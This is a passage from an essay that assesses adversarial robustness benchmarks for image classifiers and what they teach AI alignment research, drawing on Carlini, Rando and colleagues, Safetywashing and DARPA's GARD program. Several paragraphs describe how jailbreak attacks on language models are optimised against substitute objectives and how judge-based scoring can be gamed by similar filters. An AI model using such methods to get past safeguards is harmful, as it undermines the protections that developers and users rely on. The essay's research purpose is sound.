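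Carlini argued that researchers studying the adversarial robustness of image classifiers had worked under unusually good conditions. Their objective, to give the altered picture its original label, is simple and formal. Their models are differentiable, so a tester can look for errors with the same gradient descent that developers use for training. Security researchers can't run gradient descent on a compiled C++ program, so people have to find its bugs one by one. For image classifiers, the search is automatic in principle, and Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new defense worked.

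Researchers kept publishing defenses that failed, even after Carlini and others had written roughly 50 pages of advice on how to test a defense properly. A one-character change could still break a defense published at a top security conference.

Carlini also looked at the field's best work, plotting the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time, as measured by AutoAttack. In 2020, the scores seemed to be rising roughly linearly, on course to reach about 90% by the time of the talk, but they leveled off. He acknowledged that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the model and can change any pixel. But he said that after more than nine thousand papers, models still could not reliably tell a cat from guacamole, which a five-year-old can do.

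Fort quotes Carlini's summary as saying the field "got nowhere", and treats this as a reason to try harder. In the published transcript, Carlini says the field made very limited progress. That is more accurate, because the best score rose by almost 30 points between 2017 and 2024. The number of papers also overstates the work on defenses. When Carlini's group later searched the literature for AutoAdvExBench, only about one in six of the papers they found seemed likely to propose a defense. That is still a lot of work, but most of the gain came from a handful of methods.

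Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples. A safety plan has this requirement if it works only when a model responds correctly to every input an attacker could construct, and Carlini expects anyone who tries to meet it to fail. He said there were many ways to avoid the requirement but did not describe any. FAR.AI's suggestion to keep auditing tools out of training is probably one.

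Carlini thought language models would be harder to work with than image classifiers. A developer may want a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever an answer does so and 0 otherwise. Even that function would not be enough, because gradient descent needs one that changes smoothly as an attack gets closer to success. Researchers can use a substitute, such as the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help, but if an attack based on the substitute fails, a different request might still succeed. Text also consists of separate words, so an attacker can't change it a tiny amount at a time. He worried that testing would consist of people trying whatever they could think of, and that nobody would know which defenses worked.

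Adam Gleave, who worked on the attacks on Go programs, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might. He roughly estimated that an attacker can adjust about a million continuous values in an image, while a text may have only a thousand words, each chosen from about a hundred thousand possibilities. He was more concerned about evaluation, because if someone solved the problem for language models, he would have no reliable way to find out.

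### What researchers gained from the benchmark

Carlini's talk also contains the best argument for the benchmark. Each defense came with a robustness score and a stated limit on how much a picture could be altered. A picture altered within that limit either changes the model's answer or doesn't, so he could say that the defenses had failed. Pierce had complained that machine translation researchers were deceived by theories. Robustness researchers had attractive theories too, including some based on human vision, but anyone with a better attack could test them. In 2020, researchers used AutoAttack to distinguish adversarial training from many ideas that only seemed to work. Without an exact measure, many of the failed defenses might still count as progress.

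The dispute over Fort's defense shows how useful a well-defined benchmark can be. Within about four months, each side had found faults in the other's work, because anyone could measure the model's accuracy and the size of the changes to the images. More measurements could settle their remaining disagreements, which is rarely true of disputes about whether a system is aligned.

The field also developed adaptive evaluation, which doesn't depend on pictures, and researchers now apply the same approach to language models.

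These gains are more in testing defenses than in building them. Researchers who know which defenses fail don't necessarily know how to build one that works. Researchers also learned much of the evaluation method by going beyond the standard test and breaking defenses that had done well on it. This history supports using a precise benchmark to check claims, but gives less reason to make a higher score the goal of a research program.

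### A reassessment from within the field

*Position*, a 2025 paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. It describes robustness to small changes in an image as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. It argues that researchers have since moved to language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

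In vision, researchers need to limit how much an attack can change a picture because the right answer depends on the picture. Without a limit, an attack could replace a cat with a dog, which isn't interesting. A dangerous answer from a language model is unwanted whatever the question was, so researchers have no natural limit to set on the input. This makes it hard for them to compare attacks or defenses.

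Scoring is also less reliable for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge. It can get a nearly perfect score because the filter blocks the answers that the judge would count as harmful, while both miss other harmful answers. As with an attack that gets stuck, the score improves without a matching improvement in safety. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

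Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who want a scientific understanding of attacks on language models should work on formal, well-defined sub-problems, as researchers did with small changes to images. If researchers can't make progress on those, they add, there is little hope for the broader problems. They also see good reason to expose real security weaknesses, and they accept a vague definition of harm for that purpose if the danger is clear. They are replying to the view, held by some people, that the move to language models is a sign of maturity because the field is finally working on real security problems, when it could have defined toy ones, for instance by limiting attackers to a prefix of fixed length.

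This is close to Fort's position. Carlini had told alignment researchers to avoid problems that contain adversarial examples, but the two pieces of advice are compatible. Researchers can study a formal sub-problem to learn how attacks and defenses behave, and still avoid safety plans that depend on solving it.

Drawing conclusions about large problems from small ones also requires care, because the large problem may be easier in one respect. The benchmark attacker knows every weight in the model, whereas a company that runs an AI system can keep the weights private and limit the number of queries.

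### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

A clear measure is only one reason to choose a problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) rates 12 safety problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. The table gives its ratings for adversarial robustness.

| Criterion | Question | Rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
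| Importance | How much risk would substantial progress remove? | 2 | It would directly reduce risks from potential permanent catastrophes |
| Neglectedness | How much research are people already doing? | 1 | It is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences |
| Tractability | How much progress can researchers expect? | 2 | They can expect reliable, continual progress |

Adversarial robustness was the only problem on the list to get the lowest rating for neglectedness. That counts against Fort's proposal, because one more researcher usually adds less in a crowded field. The tractability rating now looks too high for the standard benchmark, where scores rose slowly after 2021 and then stopped rising. Carlini, who helped write the paper, was much more pessimistic in his talk three years later.

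Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ratings as a rough snapshot and include some exceptions. They considered robustness to unforeseen attacks fairly neglected even in 2021. They also thought newcomers might do more good on a popular problem with obvious next steps than on one where nobody knows how to begin. This is a fair argument for using the benchmark to train new researchers, but it doesn't support a large concerted effort.

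They accept that simplified problems help progress, but warn against focusing too much on any one of them. They suggest studying visible changes to images, attacks whose form the developers don't know in advance, and attackers who can only query a system. They also recommend testing learned reward functions for errors that another system could exploit, a problem much closer to alignment researchers' concerns.

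Fewer people seem to be working on the vision benchmark now, so it might be rated as more neglected. But people prefer neglected problems because they expect to find easy gains that others have overlooked, and such gains are less likely to exist when researchers have left a problem after its easy gains ran out.

### Testing whether a score only tracks general ability

A safety score can also be a poor target if it rises whenever models become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues warn that developers can then present ordinary improvements as safety work. Researchers may also spend years on a problem that larger models would have solved anyway.

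Ren and colleagues test for this by measuring how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capabilities. For language models, they combine the results of many ordinary benchmarks into one capabilities score, using the direction in which the models differ most. For vision models, they simply use accuracy on ImageNet. They then compute the Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranks on the two measures:

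$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. The formula assumes there are no ties. The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for accuracy and 2, 5, 4, 3 and 1 for robustness. The squared differences add up to 28, and the correlation is −0.4.

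Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low and, for comparison, cite one of 81.5% between the math scores on two American college entrance exams. In their tests of 63 adversarially trained vision models, accuracy under PGD on ImageNet had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy. For ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs, the correlation was 97.9%. Researchers have presented both as tests of robustness, but building a more accurate model is enough to improve the ImageNet-A score.

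Vision robustness therefore passes this test. A 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues described robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", which would mean a correlation near zero. The negative correlation suggests that the more accurate models in this group tended to be less robust.

The choice of models could explain some of the negative correlation. Training with a larger perturbation budget usually makes a model more robust and less accurate, so models trained with different budgets could show a negative correlation for that reason alone. On CIFAR-10, the leading model's clean and robust accuracy both rose between 2017 and 2024. Ren and colleagues also used PGD, which can miss errors that AutoAttack finds, and a budget of 8/255, twice the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. Whatever the exact figure, ordinary models don't become robust just by becoming more accurate.

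Ren and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would also pass, because its correlation with capabilities would be close to zero.

They suggest judging safety techniques partly by whether they make safety improve with scale. If a technique does, researchers can rely on larger models for further gains and work on something else. Adversarial training partly meets this standard, since its results improved with more images and larger networks. By this reasoning, researchers have little to gain from repeating it at larger scale. The remaining research problem is to find a method that improves faster with scale, and researchers can't tell from the leaderboard where to look for one.

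### Where the money and people went

Ren and colleagues say that widely used benchmarks influence where research effort and funding go. The main US government program on adversarial examples only partly supports this claim. DARPA (2019) announced the program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in February 2019, using the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The call for proposals anticipated multiple awards in one technical area and a single award in another. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described their part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

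DARPA's GARD program began before RobustBench existed, so the leaderboard can't have been the reason for the funding. According to the program page, *GARD*, tests of robustness often use simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security. DARPA therefore had its researchers build a separate testbed with more realistic scenarios, and asked for defenses that would work against broad categories of attack. The agency had once helped make the common task standard in machine translation, but in this case it funded a new test instead of better results on the old one.

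GARD produced useful public tools. In late 2021, DARPA released the Armory testbed, a library of attacks and defenses, and a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors (DARPA, 2021). It also released practice defenses from Google Research, all known to be broken, so that researchers could learn to find faults. Bruce Draper, GARD's program manager, compared this openness to cryptography, where systems improve because anyone may try to break them. Carlini's group later used the practice defenses in AutoAdvExBench, which includes textbook defenses from Google's self-study course. By March 2024, DARPA had given defensive tools from the program to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

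The evidence about where researchers went is better. Adversarial robustness was one of the most popular topics in machine learning by 2021, and many groups submitted new models to RobustBench until 2024. Entries then stopped, although scores were still well below their estimated ceiling. Rando and colleagues describe how the field's attention had moved to language models. A clear benchmark helped researchers coordinate while they were interested in the problem, but it didn't keep them working on image classifiers once a more important kind of system appeared.

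### How vision robustness compares with a good target

The table lists the conditions for a good target that these arguments suggest, and how far vision robustness has met each one.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A formal goal with known answers | Mostly | The correct label almost always stays the same within the limit |
| A score that rises only with real improvement | No | The attack may get stuck |
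| A test that competitors can't prepare for | No | The test images and AutoAttack are public |
| Results that outsiders can check | Partly | Anyone can verify an altered picture, but much of the code for defenses no longer runs |
| A score that doesn't just track general ability | Yes | More accurate models are not automatically more robust |
| Steady progress | Until about 2020 | Gains then slowed, and the leaderboard has had no new record since 2024 |
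| Room for more researchers | Not in 2021 | The field was crowded; many researchers have since left, but the easy gains are gone |
| Methods that carry over to alignment | Partly | Methods for testing defenses have carried over, but no defense has yet been shown to |
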